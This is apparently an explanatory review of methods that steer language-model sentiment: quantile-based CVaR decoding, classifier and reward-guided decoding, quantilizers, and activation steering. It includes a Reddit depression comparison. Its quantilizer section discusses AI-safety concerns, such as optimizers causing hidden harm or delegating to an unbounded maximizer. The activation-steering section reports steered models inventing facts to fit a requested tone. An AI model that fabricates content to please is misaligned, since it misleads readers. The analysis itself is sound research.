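To cover positive text, they also fit α for the upper tail and subtract it from 2, so an upper-tail value of 0.05 becomes 1.95. On this combined scale, 0.05 is extremely negative, 1 is neutral and 1.95 is extremely positive. A writer's score is the average over many sentences. Choosing the single α that best fits all the sentences would be more fragile, because one cheerful sentence can make every low value nearly impossible.

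### Recovering a known α

To test the method, Gagne and Dayan had GPT-2 write 500 sentences at each of five values of α, from 0.05 to 0.75, in both directions, and treated each set as the work of one writer. The estimated and true values had a correlation above 0.99. The method picked the correct value 90% of the time with all 500 sentences and 77% of the time with 50. Guessing among ten values would succeed about 10% of the time.

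This test favours the method because the same quantile model steered the text and then analysed it, so the same errors affect both steps. Human writers don't choose words by the steering rule, so the test can't show that α describes them.

Gagne and Dayan also tried the method on four well-known passages, chosen because they thought each strongly conveyed one emotion. Churchill's "We shall fight on the beaches" speech had an average upper-tail α of 0.31 for determination, and Oprah Winfrey's eulogy for Rosa Parks had 0.40 for admiration. Each passage had a low α only for the expected emotion. But these are extreme cases, and most readers could have named the emotion without a model.

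### Reddit users who report depression

Gagne and Dayan compared 192 users who had reported a diagnosis of depression with 192 controls. The users came from the SMHD dataset, which also supplied most of the training sentences. Each user had at least 50 sentences in the validation set, from which Gagne and Dayan drew 50 at random.

| | Depression | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 192 | 192 |
| Mean α | 0.92 | 0.97 |
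| Users with a best-fitting α below 1 | 69% | 57% |

The difference in means was statistically significant (t = −2.57, p = 0.01). These averages must be on the combined scale, because almost everyone would average below 1 if only lower-tail values were used. A mean of 0.92 is therefore a slight lean towards negative sentences, which Gagne and Dayan call "a slight pessimism bias".

The t value and group sizes imply a standardised difference of about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the typical spread between users. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen user with depression would have a lower α than a randomly chosen control about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, so the true difference could be close to zero.

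The score would be nearly useless as a screening test. Suppose one user in ten has depression and a clinic flags everyone with an α below 1. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 69 of the 100 with depression and 513 of the 900 without, so only 12% of those flagged would have depression.

Fifty sentences are also too few to place one person precisely. Even with exact predictions, the average for a completely neutral writer would vary by about 0.1 from one set of 50 sentences to another, which is twice the gap between the groups. The recovery test doesn't contradict this, because most of its values were much further apart than 0.92 and 0.97.

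SMHD leaves out posts that mention mental health diagnoses and posts from mental health forums, which strengthens the comparison. The remaining posts cover subjects such as sport and politics, so the difference can't come simply from people describing their diagnosis. But the labels rely on what users said about themselves, so some controls may have had depression without mentioning it. That would tend to shrink the measured difference. Gagne and Dayan compared the means without adjusting for topic, age or gender, any of which could differ between the groups and affect the tone of the writing.

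The quantile model was not trained on the sentences in the comparison, but it was trained on others from the same dataset. Gagne and Dayan split the data by sentence, so the training set could include other sentences by the same users. This overlap probably wouldn't create a difference between the groups, but it makes the result weak evidence about new writers or other websites.

With exact predictions, α is only a sentence's rank among its possible endings, so each user's average sentiment score, a simpler measure, might have worked just as well. Gagne and Dayan don't report a comparison. The two measures could differ in an informative way. If the first few words set the range of possible endings, α measures how negative a sentence is given its opening. Someone who often begins with "I'm so tired of" could then have a normal α and a very low average score.

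We also can't tell from a low α why someone writes negatively. The person may dwell on bad possibilities, expect them to be common, or have more bad news to report. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* met a similar problem in mice exploring an unfamiliar object. It modelled cautious mice in two ways, one with a low α and one with a pessimistic initial belief about the danger, and the data could not distinguish between them. The reason is even harder to identify from Reddit posts, because the researchers don't know what happened to the writers.

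Gagne and Dayan suggest that predictions about where a person's thoughts are heading might one day flag biased thinking, such as the use of absolute words like "always", during online therapy. The predictions would have to be accurate for one person in one conversation, but their data show only a difference between group averages.

### Worry as planning

The interest in depression and anxiety comes from an earlier theory by Gagne and Dayan (2022), *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, which treats worry as planning that people do while they are not acting. In their model, a worrier gives extra probability to outcomes in the lower tail and to the situations that lead to them, then works out how to avoid those outcomes. Someone worried about missing a flight might picture the closed gate, trace it back to a failed alarm, and set a second alarm.

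*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes the model as prioritised replay with a CVaR objective. In prioritised replay, an agent rehearses past or imagined steps offline, starting with those where more planning would improve its choices most. A rare disaster has little influence on this order when the goal is the ordinary average, but switching to CVaR can move the steps before the disaster to the front.

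People mostly worry in words, so Gagne and Dayan proposed a version built on a language model with reweighted next words. It would model catastrophising, in which each "what if" leads to a worse one, such as failing an exam, then losing a place at university, then never finding work. The steered sampler could already generate bad outcomes more often than usual, which is the first half of the theory, but it has no counterpart to the second half, in which the worrier finds a way to avoid them.

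A verbal model would also have to specify when the threshold changes. With one threshold for the whole chain, the steering fades once every likely continuation is in the tail. If the threshold were reset after each sentence, each new sentence would be drawn from the worst 5% of continuations at that point. Unsteered text would reach a chain of three such sentences once in 8,000 attempts. Resetting the threshold might therefore imitate runaway catastrophising better, although it is the wrong rule for steering a single sentence.

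No study since 2023 appears to have tested the verbal model. The closest work on text is *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts* (2023), which finetuned three language models to write an unhelpful thought for a described person and prompted GPT-3.5 with one example to do the same. The user chooses the pattern of thinking, but nothing in the method corresponds to α. The aim was to produce examples of such thoughts, not to explain why people have them.

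A planning experiment that doesn't involve language raises a difficulty for the theory. In Sharp Lab's *worry as planning*, participants learned which image followed another when they moved left or right, and could use this map to plan. People who worry planned around unpleasant outcomes even when doing so could only harm them. The lab suggests they may be poor at judging when to plan. A verbal model with a low α would capture a tendency to give bad outcomes too much weight, but not poor judgment about when to plan.

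### Evidence from choices

The main human evidence for the risk-sensitive account comes from choices rather than words. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan reanalysed people's choices in the two-step task. The first choice usually leads to one pair of options but sometimes to another, and the second choice, made from that pair, may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift over time, so participants have to keep learning. A model with CVaR explained many participants' choices better than a model without risk sensitivity, and its fits showed that many of them were highly risk-averse.

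Some of this risk aversion had previously looked like habit. A person may stay with a familiar option because the alternative seems to have a worse lower tail. With a model that ignores risk, researchers can explain this only as a tendency to repeat choices or as slow learning. But Gagne and Dayan caution that the task's designers did not intend it to measure attitudes to risk, and that it can't distinguish between the fixed, precommitted and nested forms of CVaR.

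Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, used a task better suited to the purpose. In each round, participants chose between two decks of cards 30 times and saw a card from each deck after every choice. In half of the rounds, the decks had the same average value but different spreads, so a preference for the deck with the narrower spread indicated risk aversion. Lin and Dolan excluded people who performed poorly or always chose the same deck in a round, which left samples of 79 and 91. A model that learned each deck's distribution and then evaluated the deck by its CVaR fitted the choices better than all the alternatives.

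Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about rumination (repetitive negative thinking) tended to be more risk-averse. The correlation between rumination and the CVaR setting, where higher values mean more risk-seeking, was −0.22 in the first sample (p = 0.053). In the second, its size was 0.24 (p = 0.021). Lin and Dolan print the second figure without a minus sign in the results section, but describe the relationship as negative in both samples. Correlations of this size account for about 5% of the variation in rumination. They fit the worry theory, but they don't show that attention to bad outcomes causes rumination, or that either affects how people write.

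The balloon task could test the theory over longer sequences. Each pump of a virtual balloon earns a little money, and a burst loses everything earned on that balloon. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated a version with at most eight pumps and the same chance of bursting on each. At the same α, precommitted CVaR led to earlier stopping than nested CVaR. For example, with a 10% chance of bursting and an α of 0.6, precommitted CVaR favours stopping after four pumps, and nested CVaR after five or six. Someone who cared only about average earnings would use all eight.

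This is because an unfinished round can contain only good luck, which keeps lowering the precommitted player's α, as it did for the traveller near the lava pit. Sui and colleagues also report in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* that more risk-averse simulated players learned the best strategy more slowly.

These are predictions about ideal players. Sui and colleagues planned to fit the models to human choices and look for links with psychiatric symptoms. In October 2026, Mahajan and Seymour still described the balloon results as preliminary.

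## How does it differ from decoding methods that push a score upwards?

Like Gagne and Dayan's method, most decoding methods that control sentiment multiply the probability of each possible next word by a factor and then rescale, but the factor differs. Gagne and Dayan use the share of predicted final scores beyond a threshold, which steers the text toward a fixed part of the range of scores for that prompt. The other methods usually favour words that make a text more positive, or more likely to count as positive, and several have a setting for how strongly they do this.

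| Method | Factor for each next word |
|---|---|
| *GeDi* (2020) | probability that the text belongs to a class, raised to a power |
| *FUDGE* (2021) | probability that the finished text will have a property |
| *DExperts* (2021) | probability under an "expert" model divided by probability under an "anti-expert", raised to a power |
| *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), *Controlled Decoding* (2024) | exponential of the expected reward |
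| *Q♯* (2025) | expected value of the exponential of the reward |
| Gagne and Dayan (2023) | share of end scores beyond the threshold |

### A classifier's probability

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) finetuned a small language model on film reviews, each preceded by a code marking it as positive or negative. Given a code, the model predicts which words are likely in that kind of review. By Bayes' rule, comparing its predictions under the two codes gives the probability that the text is positive after each possible next word. The comparison cancels whatever the two kinds of review have in common, so a word like "cinematic", which both codes make likely, gains little from either.

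The small model tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text by itself, but when it guided GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it could control the tone of text that continued the opening of a book chapter.

Krause and colleagues raise the class probability to a power greater than 1 to strengthen the effect. In the earlier three-word example, the shares of A, B and C below the threshold were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and the correct new probabilities were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Squaring the shares first changes the new probabilities to 0.01, 0.14 and 0.85. But a finished sentence is either in the tail or not, so its share is 1 or 0, and squaring changes neither. The power therefore mostly makes sentences start the same way, rather than selecting for more extreme ones.

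Yang and Klein chose not to add a similar strength setting to *FUDGE* because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. Their unmodified rule was still strong enough for a difficult target. They gave GPT-2 medium the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets and asked for a second line that had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. The unsteered model never succeeded, a finetuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the steered model succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic checks only 45% of the time, which suggests that the checks reject many good lines.

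*FUDGE* becomes the quantile method if the property is "the end score is at or below q". The classifier is trained on every prefix of each training sentence, labelled 1 if the sentence's end score is at or below q and 0 if not. Its output then estimates the share of continuations with end scores at or below q, and the multiplication and rescaling are the same as in the quantile method. Because both methods use the same exact rule, Gagne and Dayan are unfair to list *FUDGE* among methods that bias the next word "heuristically".

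A classifier trained for one threshold might do better in the extreme tail, where the quantile model can't distinguish a share of 0.01 from one of 0.04. But each new prompt or α would need another classifier, unless the classifier took q as an extra input.

A label such as "positive" also differs from a tail as a target, because it fixes what the text must be like, however common or rare that is for the prompt. If 90% of a prompt's likely endings are positive, conditioning on the label gives a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats and leaves mild and rapturous endings in their usual proportions. If only 1% are positive, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Setting α instead fixes how rare the text must be for its prompt, so the absolute sentiment varies from prompt to prompt.

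### A ratio of two language models

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combines the base model with two others, an expert trained on text with the wanted quality and an anti-expert trained on text without it. A word gains probability if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. In tests of detoxification and sentiment control, this did better than earlier methods on both automatic measures and human ratings. The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could use small experts to steer the much larger GPT-3.

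The ratio is close to Gagne and Dayan's factor, but not the same. Suppose the expert perfectly models GPT-2's tail sentences and the anti-expert perfectly models all its other sentences. If a fraction h of a word's continuations fall below the threshold, the ratio is proportional to h/(1 − h), the odds of ending in the tail. In the three-word example, the new probabilities would be 0.08, 0.26 and 0.66, so C gets slightly more than its correct 0.60.

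A word's odds of ending in the tail and the share of its endings there are nearly equal when both are small, but the difference grows as the tail becomes more likely. If one word makes the tail certain, its odds are infinite, and using the ratio then excludes every other word, even one with 90% of its endings in the tail.

### The exponential of expected reward

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) replaces the classifier with a reward model, which predicts how much of the wanted quality the finished text will have. The reward model is a finetuned GPT-2 small, trained to predict the final reward from every prefix. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a similar predictor, and both methods multiply a word's probability by

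exp(λ × expected reward after the word)

where λ is the strength. At λ = 0 nothing changes. At λ = 10, a word with an expected reward of 0.5 gains a factor of 20 over a word with 0.2.

Mudgal and colleagues derive the exponential rule by maximizing, for each word, λ times the gain in expected reward minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-word probabilities. They prove that the rule is the unique solution to this one-word problem, but note that planning one word at a time is more restrictive than optimizing the whole text.

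The difference matters because the expected reward is calculated as if the base model would write the rest of the text, but the steered sampler will write it and can favor a good ending that the base model would rarely produce.

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with an example in which the sampler chooses between two branches. The left branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. The exponential of the expected reward is higher for the left branch, so as λ increases, the sampler goes left every time and gets 0.1, even though it could have steered to the reward of 1 on the right.

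The correct factor is the average of the exponential over all the possible rewards, not the exponential of the average. With λ at 10, the two calculations give:

| Branch | Exponential of the mean | Mean of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Left (always 0.1) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Right (1 in 5% of cases, otherwise 0) | 1.6 | 1,102 |

If the base model is equally likely to take either branch, a sampler using the exponential of the mean goes right 38% of the time, while one using the mean of the exponential goes right 99.8% of the time.

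### Learning the distribution of the reward

To calculate the mean of the exponential, Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the distribution of the final reward from a prefix. This makes their method the closest of these to Gagne and Dayan's. Both predict how the unsteered base model's text will turn out, both train on final outcomes instead of later predictions, and both can change the strength without retraining. One quantile model works for every α, and one of Zhou and colleagues' networks works for every λ. (They write the strength as 1/η.)

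The two methods calculate different quantities from the distribution. Gagne and Dayan calculate the share beyond a threshold, which treats every ending in the tail alike. Zhou and colleagues calculate an average in which each step up in reward counts for more than the last. Neither quantity can be calculated by a network that predicts only the mean. A quantile model could be used for both, because it could approximate the exponential rule by averaging the exponential over its ten predicted quantiles.

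Zhou and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, so the distribution depends only on p, the probability of a right answer. The factor is then 1 − p + p × exp(λ). When λ is large, this is almost proportional to p, as in Yang and Klein's rule.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 69.1% without steering, 77.8% with the older rule (the exponential of the mean) and 78.4% with the new rule. The KL divergence from the base model was 6.39 nats with the older rule and 2.65 with the new one. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9%, 45.3% and 46.7% in the same order, and the KL divergence fell from 26.8 to 8.69 nats. The new rule is only slightly more accurate than the older one, but it stays much closer to the base model.

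Zhou and colleagues' training procedure also avoids a mismatch in the quantile model, which is trained on Reddit sentences but applied to steered GPT-2 text. They have the steered model write up to a random point, let the base model finish, and train on the result, so the network learns from the kind of prefixes it will be given in use. A second round of this raised accuracy on held-out problems from 82.3% to 83.5% for GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% for MATH. A similar round would be easy to add for sentiment, since GPT-2 and the classifier can produce as many scored sentences as needed.

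### Correcting whole samples

Every method so far depends on its predictions for unfinished text. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* adds a correction for errors in those predictions. The sampler writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. At intervals it randomly selects a new set from these drafts in proportion to their weights, so promising drafts get copied and poor ones are dropped. The "twist" is the learned prediction for a prefix, which has the same role as the share below the threshold.

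The weights cancel the errors that would otherwise build up over a sentence. In the earlier example, where a prefix's predicted share was 0.36 instead of 0.30, multiplying the weight of each draft that passes through the prefix by 0.30/0.36 cancels the overestimate. The last weight uses the real score, so a draft that ends on the wrong side of a threshold gets a weight of zero. With enough drafts, the samples approach the exact target even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions require many more drafts.

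One experiment used a cut-off tail like Gagne and Dayan's, targeting children's stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. The small model in the experiment almost never writes such stories, so generating ordinary drafts and discarding those that missed the target could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. Copying and deleting drafts from the base model eventually sampled the target almost exactly. Word-by-word reweighting with the learned predictions did so with far fewer drafts, and adding the correction made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that plain reweighting can sample a rare tail when the predictions are accurate.

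The predictor's training method greatly affects how closely the text matches the target. The same work compared four training methods by the KL divergence between the reweighted text and the exact target, where 0 is a perfect match. Yang and Klein's classifier training was the least accurate of the four on both one-star reviews beginning "I bought this" (1.01 nats) and toxic stories (3.24 nats). A contrastive method gave 0.55 and 1.11. It raises the predictions for prefixes of text that fits the target and lowers them for prefixes that the current predictions weight too heavily. Like Yang and Klein's classifier, the quantile model learns from the one observed ending of each prefix, so it may have the same weakness.

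A sampler can also steer text without a trained predictor. For each candidate word, it drafts a rough completion and scores it with a verifier, which can be any classifier of finished text. The verifier's gradient indicates how the score would change if the completion were slightly different, so a single scored draft can be used to estimate the average score over many similar completions. This average becomes the word's factor. The approach has outperformed picking the best of several drafts at producing positive film reviews and at making text more or less toxic. It should do less well with a prefix such as "I opened the letter and felt", because if the draft contains bad news, small changes to it reveal little about the endings with good news.

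### Three target distributions

With perfect predictions, the choice between these methods becomes a choice of target. Let p(s) be the base model's probability of a sentence, z(s) its score and F(s) the share of the base model's sentences that score lower. There are three common targets for high scores:

- **Cut-off tail:** keep p(s) for the sentences in the top share α, set the rest to zero, and rescale.
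- **Exponential tilt:** multiply p(s) by exp(λ × z(s)) and rescale.
- **Best-of-n:** write n complete drafts and keep the one with the highest score. If no two sentences have the same score, this multiplies the probability density by n × F(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

The tilt depends on the size of the differences between scores, whereas the tail and best-of-n depend only on their order. For the invented train and letter prefixes, the tail with an α of 0.5 diverges from the base model by 0.69 nats in both cases. A tilt toward negative endings with a λ of 10 diverges by 0.73 nats for the letter but only 0.04 for the train, so it stays close to the base model when the possible endings differ little in sentiment.

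Applying the tilt to each sentence's rank, F(s), instead of its score allows the targets to be compared on equal terms. The base model's average rank is 0.5. The best of ten drafts has an average rank of 10/11, or 0.909, and its KL divergence from the base model is ln 10 − 9/10, or 1.40 nats. Mudgal and colleagues use this KL formula as an upper limit because ties reduce the true value. An upper tail with probability α has an average rank of 1 − α/2, which equals 0.909 when α is 0.182.

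| | Tail, α = 0.182 | Best of 10 | Exponential tilt of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Outside the top 18.2% | 0% | 13.4% | 13.5% |
| In the top 1% | 5.5% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Largest increase for any sentence | 5.5 times | 10 times | 11 times |

The tilt has the lowest KL divergence of any distribution with the same average rank, and best-of-10 is within 0.01 nats of it. The tail's divergence is 0.30 nats higher than best-of-10's. A tail with the same divergence as best-of-10, 1.40 nats, would have an α of 0.25 and an average rank of only 0.877.

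This drawback comes with two benefits. Every sentence is in the chosen range, whereas about one in seven from the other methods falls short of it, and no sentence becomes more than 5.5 times as likely as it was before. Best-of-10 and the tilt make up for their weaker sentences by producing more of the highest-scoring ones.

That matters if some of the top scores are mistakes. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.1% of sentences are nonsense that the classifier has misjudged. They would make up 0.55% of the tail's output, 1.0% of best-of-10's and 1.1% of the tilt's. If the classifier is reliable and the user wants the most positive text possible, best-of-n's larger share of top-scoring sentences is an advantage over the tail.

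### Quantilizers

Work on AI safety had already used the cut-off tail. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests, as an example, a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer's output is exactly the ideal steered distribution for positive text if the base distribution is GPT-2's sentences, the measure of success is the end score and the fraction is α.

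Taylor worried that a measure of success usually leaves something out. An agent told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash. The more strongly it optimizes, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well and does serious harm.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/α times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/α times the base distribution's, provided that hidden costs are never negative. If GPT-2 writes something libellous in one sentence out of 10,000, a perfect sampler with α at 0.05 does so in at most one out of 500. This limit holds even if nobody knows which sentences are libellous.

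*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out two more of Taylor's results. The first is that, for a given limit on how much likelier any action can become, no strategy has a lower worst-case hidden harm than the limit implies. The second is that taking the top fraction gives the highest average score of any strategy that stays within the limit. The tail is therefore the best target when the limit applies to each outcome, just as the exponential tilt is the best target when the limit applies to the total KL divergence.

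A simple calculation shows how to choose α. Measure success by rank, and suppose that the base distribution's average hidden harm is 0.005 in the same units. Taking the top 10% gives an average rank of 0.95 and a hidden harm of at most 0.05, which leaves at least 0.90. Taking the top 1% raises the average rank to 0.995, but the hidden harm could be 0.5, so the guarantee falls to 0.495, the same as the base distribution gives. Selecting beyond the top 10% therefore adds little to the average rank but most of the risk.

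The guarantee depends on the kind of hidden effect. *When to use quantilization* points out that taking the highest-scoring action can be better if the hidden loss from any action has a fixed limit. If actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, a quantilizer has no guarantee because it may exclude the rare actions that provide them, so only copying the base distribution is safe.

The best-known objection is that an agent seeking a "good enough" result might build a second agent that maximizes the score without limit, since that would be good enough. MIRI replies that this would not usually be a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution delegates to a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with α = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000.

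This reply relies on the base distribution being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, but then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. GPT-2 does not provide one, since some of Gagne and Dayan's negative samples were insulting. When α is 0.05, the 1/α limit lets steering make insults up to 20 times as common as in unsteered text.

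Another objection is that the limit also applies to good outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimization to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with α at 0.01 solves it at most once in 100. This is a serious drawback for an agent doing difficult work, but it matters much less for sentiment, where an α of 0.05 already gives an average rank of 0.975 and the user often wants a certain level rather than the maximum.

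The 1/α limit also weakens when choices repeat. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a sampler chose each of five sentences separately from the top 5% of candidates for that sentence, a particular paragraph could become 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely. This is another reason to set one threshold for the whole text. Even then, prediction errors can make Gagne and Dayan's sampler exceed the limit, whereas discarding complete drafts that miss a correct threshold never exceeds it.

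### The cost of each word

Methods that score every possible next word in one pass are much cheaper than those that test candidates separately.

| Method | Computation for each word written |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | one pass of the base model |
| Krause and colleagues | one base pass and two passes of a smaller model |
| Liu and colleagues | one base pass and one each for the expert and anti-expert |
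| Mudgal and colleagues | one base pass and one pass of the predictor |
| Yang and Klein | one base pass and up to 200 candidates through a light classifier |
| *Reward-Augmented Decoding* | one base pass and one pass of GPT-2 small for each candidate |
| Gagne and Dayan | up to 50 passes of the base model |
| Best of 10 | ten base passes |

In texts of 256 tokens, Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.095 with their guide, and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's hidden states during generation. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* saves time by storing the calculations for earlier tokens, so each candidate requires work only for the new token. Scoring 50 candidates with GPT-2 small would still take about as much computation as eight passes of GPT-2 large, which has roughly six times as many parameters.

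Best-of-n also makes the user wait until all the drafts are finished. Mudgal and colleagues reduce the wait by choosing the best of several short blocks, adding it to the text and continuing from there. This reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to a tenth as many drafts. But the KL limit applies to each block, so choosing the best of ten in four successive blocks could produce a KL divergence of up to 5.6 nats instead of 1.4.

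Gagne and Dayan's quantile model could avoid running GPT-2 on every candidate by predicting the quantiles for every possible next word from the current hidden state. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so predicting ten quantiles for each would require about 50 million weights after the hidden layer of 100 units. GPT-2 large has more than ten times as many weights. This design would replace up to 50 passes through GPT-2 with little more than one, but its predictions would probably be somewhat worse. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs, scoring all the next words at once lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 81.4% on held-out GSM8K problems and from 67.4% to 66.4% on held-out MATH problems.

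## Can editing a model's internal activations set the strength of a sentiment?

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden state can make its text more positive or more negative, and multiplying the list by a larger factor usually strengthens the effect. But the factor does not correspond to any particular sentiment score or quantile. A method from October 2025 lets the user specify a score, though most answers in its published tests missed the requested score.

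### Adding a direction to the hidden state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the user adds to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model writes.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, computed a steering vector from only two short prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it continued another text. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

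Two words differ in more than sentiment, so later studies average over many examples. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used 100 pairs of texts, each with a positive and a negative version on the same topic. Their vector v is the average hidden state of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones, and steering replaces the hidden state h with

h + λ × v

where λ is the strength. A negative λ makes the text more negative.

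The effect of adding a vector depends on the layer. At the last layer, the model scores each word with a weighted sum of the hidden state, then converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential. Adding λ × v there multiplies each word's probability by exp(λ × c) before rescaling, where c is a constant for that word (leaving aside a normalisation step in some models). The word "but" would get the same factor after "I'd love to chat," as after "The food was awful,", although it usually introduces something negative in the first case and something positive in the second. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers combine it with the context, so its effect on a word can depend on what came before. Turner and colleagues found that middle layers worked best.

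### A dial without units

The strength is only a multiplier on the vector, and its meaning depends on how the researchers built that vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives typical values from −1 to 1. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measures strength as a fraction of the average size of the model's activations.

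| Study | What a strength of 1 adds | Strengths used |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | the difference between two prompts | typically 3 to 15 |
| Braun and colleagues | the average difference between 100 pairs of texts | −5 to 5 |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | a vector of fixed length | typically −1 to 1 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | a vector as large as the average activation | −0.1 to 0.1 for most behaviour tests |

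A strength of 1 is therefore mild in the first study and far outside the range used in the last study's behaviour tests. Turner and colleagues choose the strength by trying a range of values. By contrast, an α of 0.05 refers to the lowest 5% of endings for any model and prompt.

Small choices in building the vector also change its effect. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. When they took the vector from the first of the four tokens that end every prompt, they succeeded for 74.5% of the fears, but when they used the second, they succeeded for only 9.3%. The first token worked best of the four for fears but worst for moods. Their own method, which selects tokens and layers by how strongly they attend to the words that describe the concept, succeeded for about 95% of all the concepts.

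A user can calibrate the dial by measuring its results. Braun and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B summarise news articles at several strengths and averaged the sentiment scores from a word-list method and a classifier, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Strength (λ) | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| −2 | −0.55 |
| −1 | −0.30 |
| 0 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.79 |

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 raises the average sentiment score by 0.59, but lowering it from −1 to −2 lowers the average by only 0.25. A strength of about 1.5 should give an average of 0.5, but only for this model, this vector and similar articles. Choosing a strength also controls only the average. At a strength of 1, the scores had a spread of about 0.5 around their mean of 0.20, so many summaries were neutral or negative.

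### What strong steering does to the text

Braun and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. Steering changed sentiment in the intended direction across datasets and model sizes, but steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced text quality.

As the strength increased, the models first began to invent facts that suited the requested tone. One article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. At a strength of 1.5, a model wrote in its summary that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector until the summary no longer made sense.

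To measure the invention of facts, human evaluators counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries per setting from a smaller model (Llama 3.2 1B) and a larger one (Llama 3.1 8B):

| Steered property | Unsteered | λ = −1.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, smaller model | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Sentiment, larger model | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Readability, smaller model | 4 | 7 | 5 |

For the larger model, steering readability at −1.5 raised the count only from one to two. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a summary can become simpler without changing what it reports, whereas a cheerful summary of bad news has to leave things out or make things up. The small model's contradictions doubled at about the strength that would give it an average sentiment of 0.5.

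Adding a vector to a model's activations does not limit how far the output can move from the base model's usual text, so the output can become incoherent. Gagne and Dayan's ideal sampler can raise the probability of any text by at most a factor of 1/α, which would keep incoherent text rare.

One way to limit the damage to the text is to steer at fewer tokens. Braun and colleagues compared the hidden state at each token with the averages for positive and negative examples, and did not steer where it was already beyond the positive average. This reduced the damage but also weakened control over the sentiment.

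Another option is to combine a weaker vector with an instruction. Asking Gemma 3 12B for an optimistic or critical summary and steering it in the same direction at a strength of 0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5, respectively. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do this. The combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, but very strong steering still ruined the text.

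### Editing until the prediction meets a target

In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) specify a target score instead of a steering strength. Their method, Pre-Control, trains a value function to predict the final score from the hidden state, then edits the hidden state at each token until the prediction matches the target. They tested it on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, not on sentiment.

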